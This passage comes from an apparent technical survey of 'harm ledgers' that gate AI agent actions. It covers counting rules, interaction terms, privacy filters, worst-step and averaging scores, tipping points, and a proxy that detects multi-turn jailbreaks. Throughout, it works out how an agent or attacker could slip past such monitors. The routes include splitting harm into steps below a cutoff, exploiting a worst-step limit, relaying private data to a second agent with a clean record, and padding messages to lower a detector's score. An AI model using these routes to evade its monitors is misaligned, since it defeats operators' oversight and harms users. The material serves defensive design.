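A yes-or-no ledger reaches its maximum at the first harm, so later harms in the same run don't change the balance. The AgentDojo ledger recorded 169 harmful events in 130 Qwen2.5 runs and 257 in 221 Qwen3 runs. The balance therefore did not reflect 39 events for Qwen2.5 (23% of the total) and 36 for Qwen3 (14%).

It also ignores severity, since a $10 transfer and a $1 million transfer both set the balance to 1. The gate may still stop a second harmful step if that step's score is above the threshold. But nothing after the first harm affects the choice of threshold, so a threshold that lets a minor event lead to a disaster looks no worse than one that stops the agent right after the minor event.

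Repairs don't count either, and Yu and colleagues note that an operator who wants to credit them would need a different measure of loss.

A designer can fix the counting problem by using several flags for the same kind of harm, which the definition of a harm ledger allows. One flag could mark at least one leak, another at least two, and so on up to five, with each adding 0.2 to the balance, so two leaks would give 0.4. The guarantee still holds because the flags never turn off.

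But using a graded ledger changes what the guarantee means. With a yes-or-no ledger, an average balance of at most 0.05 means that at most 5% of runs contain a declared harm. With the graded ledger, the same average allows a single leak in 25% of runs, or five leaks in 5% of them. The yes-or-no ledger is better for an operator who mainly wants to avoid any leak, and the graded one is better if the number of leaks matters more.

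### Harm from stopping halfway

Stopping can cause harm, and neither guarantee accounts for this. Schneider describes a policy under which the only thing a seller may do after taking a customer's payment is provide the service. A gate can enforce this policy, but the seller can also comply by halting after the payment, which leaves the customer with nothing. A requirement that the service eventually be provided would be a liveness property, which no stopping mechanism can enforce.

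G-CARB's ledger has the same gap, because it records only harm from steps that ran. If the gate stops an agent after it charges a customer but before it places the order, the ledger records nothing for the missing order. Yu and colleagues didn't test what happens once a human or a sandbox takes over.

Counting unfinished work as harm would break the statistical proof, which requires that stopping earlier never does more harm. Suppose a threshold of 0.4 stops the agent between the payment and the order, while 0.6 lets it complete both. The agent then does more harm under the stricter threshold. A simple fix is for the gate to approve or refuse the payment and the order together, before the agent takes the money. This works only if the designer knows which steps belong together and the order can't fail for some other reason after the payment.

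## Steps that are harmful only in combination

To measure the harm of run C, where three nearly harmless steps combine to leak a private field, a designer also has to know which steps to consider together. The telescoping rule counts the leak's harm correctly, but only if someone already knows the harm of every prefix. Separating the harm of a combination from the harm of its parts helps show how much knowledge that takes.

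### Interaction terms

Let H(S) be the harm that a set of steps S does together, with H equal to zero when there are no steps. The interaction term for two steps is their joint harm minus their separate harms:

I(x, y) = H(x, y) − H(x) − H(y).

The interaction term is the harm two steps do together minus the sum of the harms each would do alone. It is zero for additive harm, positive for superadditive harm and negative for subadditive harm. If an encrypted file and its password are each harmless alone, their interaction term is the entire harm of the pair. Suppose an agent sends the same customer list twice. If each copy alone would do harm of 0.3, but the second adds nothing to the first, the term is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

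For three steps, the interaction term is whatever remains after subtracting the separate harms and the three pair terms:

I(x, y, z) = H(x, y, z) − H(x) − H(y) − H(z) − I(x, y) − I(x, z) − I(y, z).

In run C, the read, the copy and the email cause harm of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.05 separately, and 0.90 together. Suppose the email tool can send only the note. If the agent reads the file and emails the note without copying anything, the note is empty and the harm is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If it copies and emails without reading the private file, it has nothing private to copy, and the harm is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. If it reads and copies without emailing, the harm is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. All three pair terms are therefore zero, so a designer who tested every pair of steps would find nothing wrong. The three-way term is 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78.

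Suppose the email tool can also attach files. Reading and emailing are then enough to cause a leak, with a harm of 0.88, and copying adds only its own 0.02. The 0.78 is now the interaction term for reading and emailing, and the three-way term is zero. So a small change to one tool can create a dangerous pair of steps that didn't exist when the designer tested the agent.

The harm of any set of steps is the sum of their separate harms plus all the interaction terms among them. Adding up a fixed harm value for each step treats every interaction term as zero.

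### Why fixed charges can't make up the difference

Suppose the three steps have charges a, b and c that don't depend on earlier steps, and the budget is 0.5. The gate stops the leak only if a + b + c is more than 0.5, so at least one of the charges must be more than a third of 0.5, or about 0.167. Repeating that step alone three times would then exceed the budget.

If the email has the high charge, the gate blocks the third harmless email. If the read has the high charge, the gate blocks an agent that reads three private files for an internal summary and sends nothing. Spreading the increase evenly doesn't help, because at 0.17 per step the leak and three emails both total 0.51. For any budget, a gate with fixed charges can stop a leak of m steps only by also stopping m repetitions of one of those steps.

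*Insuring Every Action* describes a full design in which the class of a tool call depends only on the call itself, not on what the agent read earlier. If the gate won't run a call that binds an outside party, such as an email, it sends the call to a human. A gate like this can stop run C only if it is strict enough to send harmless emails to the human as well.

### How many combinations there are

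The general remedy is to estimate an interaction term for every combination of steps. Ten steps have 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. Twenty steps have more than a million, and twenty-five, the length of the longest trajectories that Dhodapkar and Pishori tested, have more than 33 million.

Most of these terms are probably zero, so a designer could try to list only the dangerous combinations. They are hard to find, because a harmless pair can still be part of a harmful triple.

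Sets also leave out the order of the steps. The three steps of run C have six possible orders, and only one of them, read then copy then email, leaks private data. If the agent sends the note before it reads the file, nothing private gets out and the harm stays at 0.12. A ledger that records only which steps happened has to assign the same harm to all six orders. If the general remedy also tracked order, then for ten steps it would have to cover 9,864,100 ordered selections instead of 1,023 subsets.

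The order of the steps matters only for some combinations. An outsider can open the encrypted file whichever message arrives first. Sending the email before reading the private field is safe only if the email contains a finished copy of the note. If it contains a link to a shared note, the agent can complete the leak later by copying the private field into that note, a step that normally has a charge of 0.02. The telescoping rule handles all of these cases because a prefix already lists the steps in order.

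### The noisy-or formula

*ToolChain-CRC* combines steps without listing their combinations. Each step gets a risk score from 0 to 1, and the score for the whole run is

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − Sₙ).

This is called noisy-or. If each S is the chance that a step fails, and the failures are independent, the product is the chance that every step is safe, and the formula gives the chance that at least one fails.

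The result always lies between the largest score and the sum of the scores. For the lower limit, take the step with the largest score, S. The product is 1 − S multiplied by factors of at most 1, so it is at most 1 − S, and one minus the product is at least S. For the upper limit, start with two steps:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab ≤ a + b.

Adding the other steps one at a time extends this to any number. With the charges from the three runs as scores, the results are:

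| Run | Largest charge | Noisy-or | Sum | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.566 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Noisy-or never exceeds the sum, so with the same charges and budget it allows every run that a plain sum allows, including run C. In run A, with a budget of 0.5, it allows eight misleading emails instead of six.

The interaction term for two steps under this formula is −ab, which is never positive. The three-way term is abc, which is 0.00005 for run C, but it would have to be 0.78 to account for the leak.

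A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because noisy-or is a sum on a logarithmic scale. Keeping the score at or below B means keeping the sum of −ln(1 − S) over all the steps at or below −ln(1 − B). Each step still adds a fixed amount to that sum, so any threshold that stops the leak also stops three repetitions of one of the leak's steps.

The formula works better if each step's score depends on the earlier steps as well. If a verifier detects the private field and gives the email a score of 0.83, the score for run C rises to 0.84. *ToolChain-CRC* allows such scores, but in that case the verifier has detected the leak and the formula has contributed very little.

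*ToolChain-CRC* also uses the same formula to decide which past runs to label as failures. If an auditor checks the three steps of run C separately and passes each one, the run's label is zero. The leak then counts as safe both when the operator chooses the threshold and when they measure how well it works. *ToolChain-CRC* warns that the method controls the wrong quantity if the risk score is poor.

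Its experiments address a different problem, in which a final answer can look fine although an earlier step failed. In a test with a running agent, a rule that scored only the final answer accepted failed runs in 35.5% of cases after the tasks became harder, against a target of 8%. The full method reduced this to 5.5%, but it intervened in 86.4% of cases. The failures were in finding a passage, using a tool or giving the answer, so an audit of single steps could detect them. The results are good evidence for scoring every step, but the experiments don't test harm that arises only from a combination of steps.

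### When the total is less than the sum

The best-studied case in which steps together do less harm than the sum of their separate harms comes from differential privacy, a method for answering questions about a database while limiting what the answers reveal about any one person. An algorithm adds random noise to each answer. The algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy, so ε works like the amount of harm assigned to a step.

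Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out two rules for adding up these charges. Basic composition is a plain sum: k queries at ε each cost at most kε. Advanced composition accepts a small failure probability δ, and outside of that the total is at most

ε(e^ε − 1)k + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

For 100 queries at 0.1 each, with a failure probability of 0.00001, the first part of the advanced bound is about 1.05 and the second about 4.80. The total is about 5.9, compared with 10 from the plain sum. A budget of 10 allows 100 queries under the plain sum and 241 under the advanced bound.

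The advanced bound can be lower than the plain sum because each noisy answer can point towards the truth about a person or away from it. Over many answers these errors partly cancel, so most of the total grows with the square root of the number of queries. With these numbers, the plain sum is lower for up to 28 queries.

The saving also depends on ignoring very unlikely outcomes. With the simplest kind of noisy yes-or-no answer, there is about a 1 in 10²⁸ chance that all 100 answers point the same way and the loss is the full 10. An operator who wants a guarantee with no exceptions still has to use the sum.

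This reduction applies to few of the harms counted for an agent, because most don't offset one another the way noisy answers can. A second lost payment, for example, doesn't offset the first.

### Filters and odometers

The advanced bound requires the analyst to fix the number of queries and the ε of each before seeing any answers. But analysts, like AI agents, usually choose the next step after seeing the last result. Rogers and colleagues define two ways to track privacy loss when queries are chosen this way. A privacy filter stops the queries before the loss exceeds a budget chosen in advance. A privacy odometer has no budget and gives a running upper bound on the loss so far, which must hold at every moment.

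The plain sum works as both, even if the analyst chooses each ε along the way. The advanced bound does not work with values chosen this way, because an analyst can watch the answers and stop when they happen to have revealed unusually much. The bound limits the chance of this at one moment fixed in advance, and the chance that it happens at some moment is higher.

Rogers and colleagues prove that no odometer can fully match the advanced bound, although the gap disappears if the failure probability is much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Filters can do better, since only the budget has to hold. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, built one that loses almost nothing compared with a fixed plan. For the same 100 queries and the same failure probability, the budgets needed are:

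| Method | Budget needed | Still valid if the analyst chooses ε along the way? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | Yes |
| Advanced bound | 5.9 | No |
| Tighter version of the advanced bound | 5.3 | No |
| Filter by Rogers and colleagues | 8.0 | Yes |
| Filter by Whitehouse and colleagues | 5.3 | Yes |

*f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter can't reliably enforce a limit by keeping a complete description of what each query can reveal, combining the descriptions and stopping at the limit. Such a filter would be more exact than one that uses a single number per query, so it might seem to allow more queries. But suppose an analyst can choose between two follow-up queries, each of which reveals more than the other in some respect. Either one keeps the total within the limit if the analyst commits to it in advance. If the analyst chooses after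 seeing the first answer, they can learn more than the limit allows.

Regehr, Hu and colleagues independently reached the same result in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026). They prove that the exact filter works for every budget only if all the permitted queries and their combinations can be ranked from least to most revealing, a condition that nearly all realistic sets of queries fail. They also show that, for the most common kind of budget, the true privacy parameters exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only slowly with the number of rounds and the strictness of the budget.

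A discount for overlapping harm in an agent's ledger may be correct for every fixed plan and still be unsafe, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. A proof that the discount is safe has to allow for that choice.

### Remembering a few facts

One way to handle superadditive harm without setting a number for every combination of steps is to let each step's charge depend on a short summary of the past. In run C, the summary only needs to record whether the agent has read private data. An outside email then has a charge of 0.05 if the agent hasn't read any and 0.83 if it has. The designer sets six charges for three kinds of steps and one yes-or-no fact, and 320 for ten kinds of steps and five such facts, however long the run is.

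Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor works this way. So does the running total of exposure that Chen uses to price refunds, except that it is an amount rather than a yes or no.

A short summary leaves out details, so like Schneider's flag, it can block harmless messages, such as a later email about the cafeteria menu. An agent can also get around the summary if it can start again with a clean one. For example, it could save the private field in a shared folder, where a second agent with no record of the read picks it up and emails it.

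Chen's remedy of pooling accounts would help here too, if the operator knows that the two agents are connected. He also suggests rolling time windows, so that opening a new session doesn't clear the record.

Pan and colleagues' gate keeps much more of the history, including the user's request, everything the agent has observed and the harm charged so far. Fixed rules check each tool call for secrets, personal data and outside recipients. A language model then scores the call in the context of the workflow, and the gate combines the two results into one charge. Scoring calls in context could catch harmful combinations that nobody listed in advance, but the charge may be wrong if the model misjudges the call. The model also receives a shortened version of the call's contents, so it could miss a secret near the end of a long message.

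### Following the data

Tracking where private data goes is a more precise remedy for leaks. The system labels the certificate as private when the agent reads it, the note inherits the label when the agent copies the field, and the gate checks for the label when the agent tries to send the note. An email about a public file has no label and goes through. Yu and colleagues list several defences that enforce security by following information or dependencies, including CaMeL, RTBAS and AgentArmor. Their own dependency graph uses such links to choose evidence for a scorer. They also describe IPIGuard, which restricts the agent to a planned graph of dependencies between tool calls.

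The labels are only useful if the system can recognise the data after the agent has handled it. Yu and colleagues tested this on their constructed leaks by removing the recorded links between steps, the exact text of the private data, or both, while keeping the thresholds fixed. The gate still identified the harmful paths when it had either kind of evidence, but without both, losses returned to the level seen with no gate.

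Information is harder to track through a language model because the model can use it without copying it. Suppose an agent reads a medical record and then emails a colleague to ask for a cancer specialist's phone number. The email contains none of the record's text, but the colleague may guess the diagnosis. The system could label everything the model writes after reading the record, but this is equivalent to remembering only that the agent has read it, and it blocks the same harmless emails.

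Tracking also misses combinations with no private source, such as the individually harmless results in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, because there may be nothing to label. Many combined harms don't involve data. For example, two purchases can each be affordable but together leave an organisation unable to pay its staff.

### Charging more when losses share a cause

One event can also cause several losses. This differs from run C, where every step works as intended and the harm comes from their combination. Suppose ten payments each have an 8% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 56.6%, the noisy-or result for run A, and the chance that all ten fail is about 1 in 90 billion. If one corrupted address book would cause all the failures, the chance of at least one falls to 8%, but the chance that all ten fail rises to 8%.

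The expected number of failures is 0.8 in both cases, so a budget for expected harm, like that of Zhang and colleagues, needs no added penalty for a shared cause. A budget meant to prevent a disaster does need one, and noisy-or cannot supply it because it assumes that failures are independent. *On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves* (2026), a paper on insurance reserves, uses the same formula for the chance that at least one business line fails, and notes that assuming independence excludes common shocks.

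*Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows that trading agents can each pass their own audit while the group remains fragile, because they react to the same market factors. As an illustration, suppose the losses of 100 agents each have a standard deviation of $1,000. If the losses are independent, their total has a standard deviation of $10,000. This rises to about $33,000 if each pair has a correlation of just 0.1, and to $100,000 if they all move together.

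A designer could use a formula like this to set a surcharge, but a correlation measured in normal conditions may be far too low for a crisis. *Asymptotic Behaviour of Unexpected Losses and Risk Ratios for Co-Monotonic Alternatives* (2026) cites a result that if even slight positive dependence can't be ruled out, extreme losses may behave as if they were perfectly dependent. The cautious choice is to assume that steps with a common cause all fail together, but this can use up the budget quickly on ordinary work.

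A shared cause can also make the charge for a single step too low. Nagaraj and Lee estimate expected harm as a product of three factors, and argue that an attacker can push all three up at once. Multiplying the factors' averages then underestimates the harm. Suppose an agent is under attack 10% of the time. During an attack, a step has a 50% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, and otherwise a 1% chance of causing a $100 loss. The average chance of a loss is 5.9% and the average size is $1,090, which gives a charge of about $64, but the true expected loss is about $501. To correct this, the designer has to multiply the factors within each situation, then average the results.

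Any surcharge depends on identifying the shared cause beforehand. Some shared causes are easy to find, such as the price alert that reaches every purchasing agent in Mohammadi's simulation, where losses can also worsen together. Nagaraj and Lee warn of a less obvious one: spreading work across many agents gives little protection if they all run on the same model, because an attack that works on one may work on all.

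## Cutoffs, peaks, averages and tipping points

"Threshold" has several meanings in a harm ledger. A cutoff is the charge below which the ledger ignores a step. A worst-step limit applies to the largest single charge so far. A tipping point is an accumulated total past which harm begins or rises sharply. The designer chooses the cutoff and the limit, but a tipping point is a fact about the world, and the designer rarely knows exactly where it is.

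With the charges from the three runs and a cutoff of 0.10, the balances at the end of each run would be:

| Run | Plain sum | Sum with cutoff | Worst step | Average | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.12 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

With a budget of 0.5, the cutoff and the worst-step rule let all ten misleading emails through, and the average also lets the deleted database through. None of the three stops the leak in run C.

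### Ignoring small charges

With a cutoff κ, the balance is the sum of the charges that are at least κ. Without a cutoff, if a cautious scorer gives every harmless step a charge of 0.01, a budget of 0.5 runs out after fifty steps of ordinary work.

But steps below the cutoff can add up to any total. An agent can reach a total M by taking n steps with a charge of M/n each, where n is any whole number larger than M/κ. Every charge is below κ, so the balance stays at zero. With a cutoff of 0.10, nine such steps can do the 0.80 of harm in run A, and 1,001 can reach a total of 100.

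Limiting the length of a run limits the hidden harm, which is at most nκ for n steps and a cutoff of κ. For 25 steps and a cutoff of 0.10, that is still 2.5, five times the budget. Keeping the hidden harm below 0.05 would require a cutoff of 0.002, and the cautious charges of 0.01 would then count again because they exceed it.

A safer design keeps the small charges in a side account and moves them to the balance whenever their total reaches κ. The balance then falls short of the plain sum by less than κ, however long the run is. In run A, this design lets seven emails through instead of six. It doesn't help if the scorer overcharges harmless steps; fixing that takes a better scorer.

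### How bank reporting law handles splitting

US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If the rule applied to each transaction separately, a customer with $27,000 could avoid a report by making three deposits of $9,000.

Federal law closes this gap in two ways. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat a day's cash transactions across all its branches as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so an $11,000 withdrawal doesn't cancel an $11,000 deposit.

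The three deposits could still go to three banks, or to one bank on three different days. Since 1986, *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, in the U.S. Code, has made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. The offence covers transactions at one or more institutions, over any number of days. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or up to ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 of takings every day commits no offence unless the purpose is to avoid reports.

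Lowering a reporting threshold doesn't stop people from splitting transactions to stay under it. The Treasury's financial crimes unit has set a temporary threshold of $1,000 for money transmitters and similar businesses in certain areas near the Mexican border. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), the unit also encourages these businesses to report transactions that look split to stay below that amount. The general rules may soon become looser, as Hill (2026) reports in *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*.

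For an agent's ledger, the bank rule's method of adding first and applying the threshold to the total is easier to copy than its ban on splitting. The ban depends on purpose, which is hard to establish for a person and probably harder for an agent that routinely breaks work into small steps. Gaps also matter less in the bank rule than in a gate. The bank rule produces a report for investigators and lets the deposit go ahead, while a gate has to allow or block an action before the harm happens.

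### Accumulated harm in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act sets a threshold in words, "significant harm". It bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people, or exploit their vulnerabilities, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause or are reasonably likely to cause such harm. The article doesn't specify whether small harms add up. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that an amendment in July 2026 didn't change this.

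The European Commission's *Recital 29* reproduces the passage from the AI Act's preamble, which says that the harms include "harms that may be accumulated over time". A recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't itself binding. The Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, also count the cumulative effects of multiple actions towards the severity of a harm, and say that short-term, reversible effects may be less significant "unless they occur frequently".

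The guidelines require "individual effects" to be material and significant in each case. This probably refers to the effects on each person, not the effects of each action, because otherwise it would contradict the passage on cumulative effects. If so, ten emails that together trick a donor out of her savings could meet the test even if no single email would.

So the Act covers accumulated harm, but only for these kinds of manipulation and exploitation. It gives no formula for adding the harms and no numerical threshold for "significant", so a designer can't derive a harm budget from it.

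### Judging a run by its worst step

Under the worst-step rule, the new balance is the larger of the old balance and the latest charge:

new balance = max(old balance, charge).

This balance never falls, so the ledger is monotone. With a limit L, the rule blocks any step with a declared charge above L. It doesn't limit the total, which can reach nL after n steps. If the deletion in run B had a charge of 0.40 instead of 0.80, a worst-step limit of 0.5 would let the agent delete one database after another, while a plain sum with the same limit would stop it before the second deletion.

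The rule is correct when a larger harm includes the smaller ones. Suppose an agent sends an outsider a customer's name, then the name and address, then the whole file. The total harm is the harm of sending the whole file, and adding up the harm of all three messages would count the name three times.

Written as history-dependent charges, the rule charges each step only for the amount by which it exceeds the previous worst:

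max(0, charge − highest charge so far).

In run A, the first email adds 0.08 to the total and the other nine add nothing. An agent could exploit this rule. Once it has taken one step with a charge of 0.49, it can take any number of further steps with charges up to 0.49 without raising the total.

### Training an agent on its worst step

An agent can also be trained with a worst-step rule. Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so a maximum or minimum must first be rewritten as a sum. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning*, add a memory variable to the information the agent sees. For a minimum, the variable holds the lowest reward so far. The first reward is unchanged. After that, the agent receives zero unless the latest reward is below the stored value, in which case it receives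 the latest reward minus the stored value. These new rewards add up to the minimum, as in the telescoping rule, so ordinary training methods work without changes.

Their two-step example shows why the memory matters. The first step gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the second, the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives 0, and a risky one, which gives 1 nine times out of ten and −2 otherwise. The aim is to maximize the average value of the lower of the two rewards.

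| First reward | Average minimum with the safe action | Average minimum with the risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

The best plan is to take the risk after a 1 and play safe after a −1, which gives an average of (0.7 − 1)/2 = −0.15. An earlier method without the memory variable always plays safe and gets −0.5. An agent that always took the risk would get −0.2, so remembering the first reward adds only 0.05. The other 0.3 of the gap comes from the earlier method picking the worse of the two fixed plans.

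Nägele and colleagues also trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft, penalizing its maximum speed. This agent achieved a better trade-off between maximum speed and its other goals than one penalized for the sum of squared speeds. The test scored both agents on maximum speed, so the result shows that it helps to train on the quantity one cares about, but not that a maximum is the right measure of harm.

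Tang and colleagues avoid the memory variable. Their method works backwards from the end of a run, combining each reward with the value of what follows, and doesn't change what the agent observes. In the two-step example, an agent trained this way can't score above −0.2 because it can't tell whether its first reward was 1 or −1. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that chance events make rules other than the sum harder to handle, and leave a full treatment to later work.

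In their own spacecraft test, an agent trained on its best single reward fired its engines aggressively and risked hard landings, while one trained on its worst reward came down cautiously. Another, trained on the sum minus a penalty for variation, stayed in the air until the run ended, because landing or crashing brings a large reward or loss. On a task of investing for high returns relative to their variability, the method scored 1.12 on average, compared with 0.48 for the method with a memory variable. But the scores varied so much across the five training runs (standard deviations of 0.92 and 0.79) that the difference could easily be chance.

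Training an agent to minimize only the harm of its worst step leaves the same loophole as the ledger. After one serious mistake, the agent has no reason to avoid others that are no worse.

### Why averages miss repetition

An average is even less sensitive to repeated harm. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) studies attackers who try to get a language model to break its rules over several messages. The paper's defence is a proxy, software between the user's application and the model. It searches each message for suspicious phrases and scores the message from 0 to 1 without calling another model.

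One natural way to score the whole conversation is a weighted average that counts later messages more. Suppose each of n messages has the same score s, and the weights are w₁ to wₙ. The average is

(w₁s + w₂s + … + wₙs) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) = s,

because s is a common factor and the weights cancel. It therefore makes no difference whether the attacker sends one such message or twenty. More generally, an average can never exceed its largest term, so if every message scores below the threshold, no number of them will reach it. Corll wrote nine attacks by hand and used a threshold of 0.7. Five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user message in them matched a suspicious pattern.

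Corll goes too far in saying that such an attack scores the same as one suspicious message in an otherwise clean conversation. If the last of four messages scores 0.5, the others score 0, and the weights rise evenly from 1 to 2, the average is about 0.17. The average reflects the share of messages that are suspicious, but not their number.

#### The replacement formula

Corll's replacement starts from the highest score and adds to it:

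score = highest message score + 0.45 × (share of messages that match a pattern) + 0.15 × (number of different categories of pattern − 1) + bonuses.

The bonuses are 0.2 if the scores keep rising over at least three messages, and 0.7 if the user keeps sending near-copies of the same message. The score can't exceed 1, and the proxy blocks the request if it reaches 0.7. Four messages that each score 0.5 in one category now get 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. If only the last of the four messages matches, with a score of 0.3, the result is 0.3 + 0.45/4 = 0.41, and the conversation continues.

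On 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). There are several reasons to be careful with these figures:

- Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from phrases in a public collection, so they contain the kind of wording that the proxy looks for. On two other datasets, where the attackers used innocent language, the formula caught nothing.
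- Corll says he tuned the formula on separate conversations, but the chart of the tuning results gives the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test. The test may not have been independent.
- Attacks made up 5.5% of the test. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack, about 93% of those blocked would be harmless.

The formula also keeps much of the weakness it was meant to remove, because only the bonus for near-copies responds to repetition itself. The 0.45 multiplies the share of matching messages, which can't exceed 1. If every message scores 0.5, the result is 0.95 after four messages and still 0.95 after twenty.

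Harmless messages lower the share, so padding works here as it does against the share of harmful steps. With patterns that score 0.3, an attacker who starts with one harmless message can send seven suspicious ones, as long as they aren't near-copies, and still score only 0.694. Corll attributes all 54 missed attacks in the test to too low a share of matching messages. Corll didn't compare the formula with a plain sum of the message scores, which would pass 0.7 after three messages of 0.3.

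### Combining the worst steps with an average

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, average only the worst part of a run. Their score is

(1 − w) × (average of the worst K steps) + w × (worst step),

where K is a fixed share of the steps, and w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the single worst step counts. The score measures how likely an agent is to fail at its task, which isn't the same as harm. The risk of a step is the largest of four warning signs: surprising wording, repetition, a mismatch between a tool call and its result, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply.

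TRACER was tested on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with three language models as the agent. The main measure was the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. TRACER's results ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, and it beat four other measures of uncertainty in all nine combinations of model and task type. The best of the others ranged from 0.53 to 0.69.

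TRACER also gave early warnings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the shop tasks, 97.3% of failed runs crossed the warning level within the first fifth of the run. Tayebati and colleagues don't report how many successful runs crossed it too, but the number is probably high, since the chance of ranking a failed run above a successful one was only 0.67 for these tasks.

In another test, taking the largest warning sign worked better than adding the signs up, although the gap was at most 0.03 in eight of the nine cases. The test combined signs within one step, so it doesn't show that a maximum is better than a sum across steps.

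The score has the same flaw for a harm ledger as the rules it combines: ten misleading emails score no higher than one. With the worst 30% of steps and w = 0.5, run A scores 0.08, run B 0.53 and run C 0.05.

Tayebati and colleagues' proof for TRACER relies on a sum. They bound the chance of failure by multiplying the average of the worst K steps by K, which gives the sum of those steps, and assuming that the remaining steps add up to very little. In run A, the three worst emails add up to 0.24 and the other seven to 0.56, so the assumption fails when harm builds up from many equal steps.

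### Harm that starts past a total

With a tipping point T, harm depends on the accumulated total S. In the simplest case,

harm = 0 if S ≤ T, and D if S > T.

Suppose again that all the emails in run A go to one donor. This time she makes a donation she will regret, a harm of 0.80, once the emails' combined effect passes 0.6. The first seven emails bring the total to 0.56 and cause no harm. The eighth brings it to 0.64 and causes all the harm, although it is no worse than the first.

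Here 0.08 measures how far an email moves the donor towards the tipping point T, rather than the harm the email does. If the designer knew T, the telescoping rule would add nothing to the total for the first seven emails and 0.80 for the eighth, and the gate would stop the run at the last safe moment. Usually T is uncertain, so the budget for the total has to leave a large enough margin below it.

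Suppose the designer's best estimate of T is 0.6, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.1. At a total of 0.5 there is a 16% chance that the donor has already tipped. For a chance of at most 1%, the budget has to be 2.33 standard deviations below the estimate:

0.6 − 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.367.

This allows four emails. The margin depends heavily on how well the designer knows T:

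| Standard deviation of the estimate | Budget for a 1% chance of tipping | Emails allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.484 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 0.367 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 0.135 | 1 |

The budget needs a separate margin for errors in the charges. If an email might move the donor 20% more than its charge, the budget of 0.367 has to shrink to 0.367/1.2, or about 0.306, which allows three emails.

As in the earlier case where one unknown email tips the donor, the expected harm rises from one email to the next. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the fifth email has a 2% chance of tipping the donor if the first four haven't, so its expected harm is about 0.016. For the seventh email, the chance is 26% and the expected harm is about 0.21.

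A smaller margin may be enough if harm grows gradually past the tipping point, so that harm = max(0, S − T). With T at 0.6, the eighth email would then cause only 0.04 of harm, and the designer could find out roughly where T is without causing a disaster. If harm instead jumps at the tipping point, going slightly over is as bad as going far over.

The total also has to include everything that pushes towards the same tipping point. Two runs of four emails are each within the budget of 0.367, but if both reach the same donor, her total is 0.64 and there is a 66% chance that she has passed her tipping point. Pooling accounts, as Chen does for refunds, would help, but here each donor needs one pooled account that also includes whatever is known about messages from other senders.

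## Letting the balance fall: decay, resets and refunds

The donor in run A may forget an exaggerated email after a few months. If the ledger still counts it in full a year later, it puts her closer to her tipping point than she really is. An operator might let a balance fall for three reasons:

- The harm has healed. An agent that floods a server with requests creates a backlog, which clears once the requests stop.
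- Old evidence says less about present danger. If charges measure how suspicious an agent looks, a strange request last month is weak evidence that an attacker controls the agent today.
- The operator needs the agent to keep working. A balance that can only rise eventually stops every agent whose harmless steps carry small charges.

Of these reasons for lowering the balance, only healing means that the harm itself has shrunk. Fading evidence changes what the operator knows, so it belongs in a separate suspicion score. Evidence doesn't always fade with time, since a planted instruction that the agent saved in its notes is as dangerous a month later. Lowering the balance to keep the agent working is a decision to accept more harm.

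### Four rules for lowering a balance

Let bₜ be the balance after step t and cₜ the charge for that step.

- Exponential decay multiplies the old balance by a decay factor f, between 0 and 1, and then adds the new charge: bₜ = f × bₜ₋₁ + cₜ.
- A sliding window adds up only the last W charges: bₜ = cₜ₋W₊₁ + … + cₜ.
- A periodic reset adds charges like a plain sum, but returns the balance to zero at the start of each period.
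- A refund subtracts an amount rₜ for harm that somebody has repaired: bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + cₜ − rₜ.

Decay is accurate if the harm shrinks at the same rate as the balance. If half of a server's backlog clears every minute, multiplying the balance by 0.5 each minute gives the actual backlog. The same formula is wrong for stolen money from the start, because the money is still missing.
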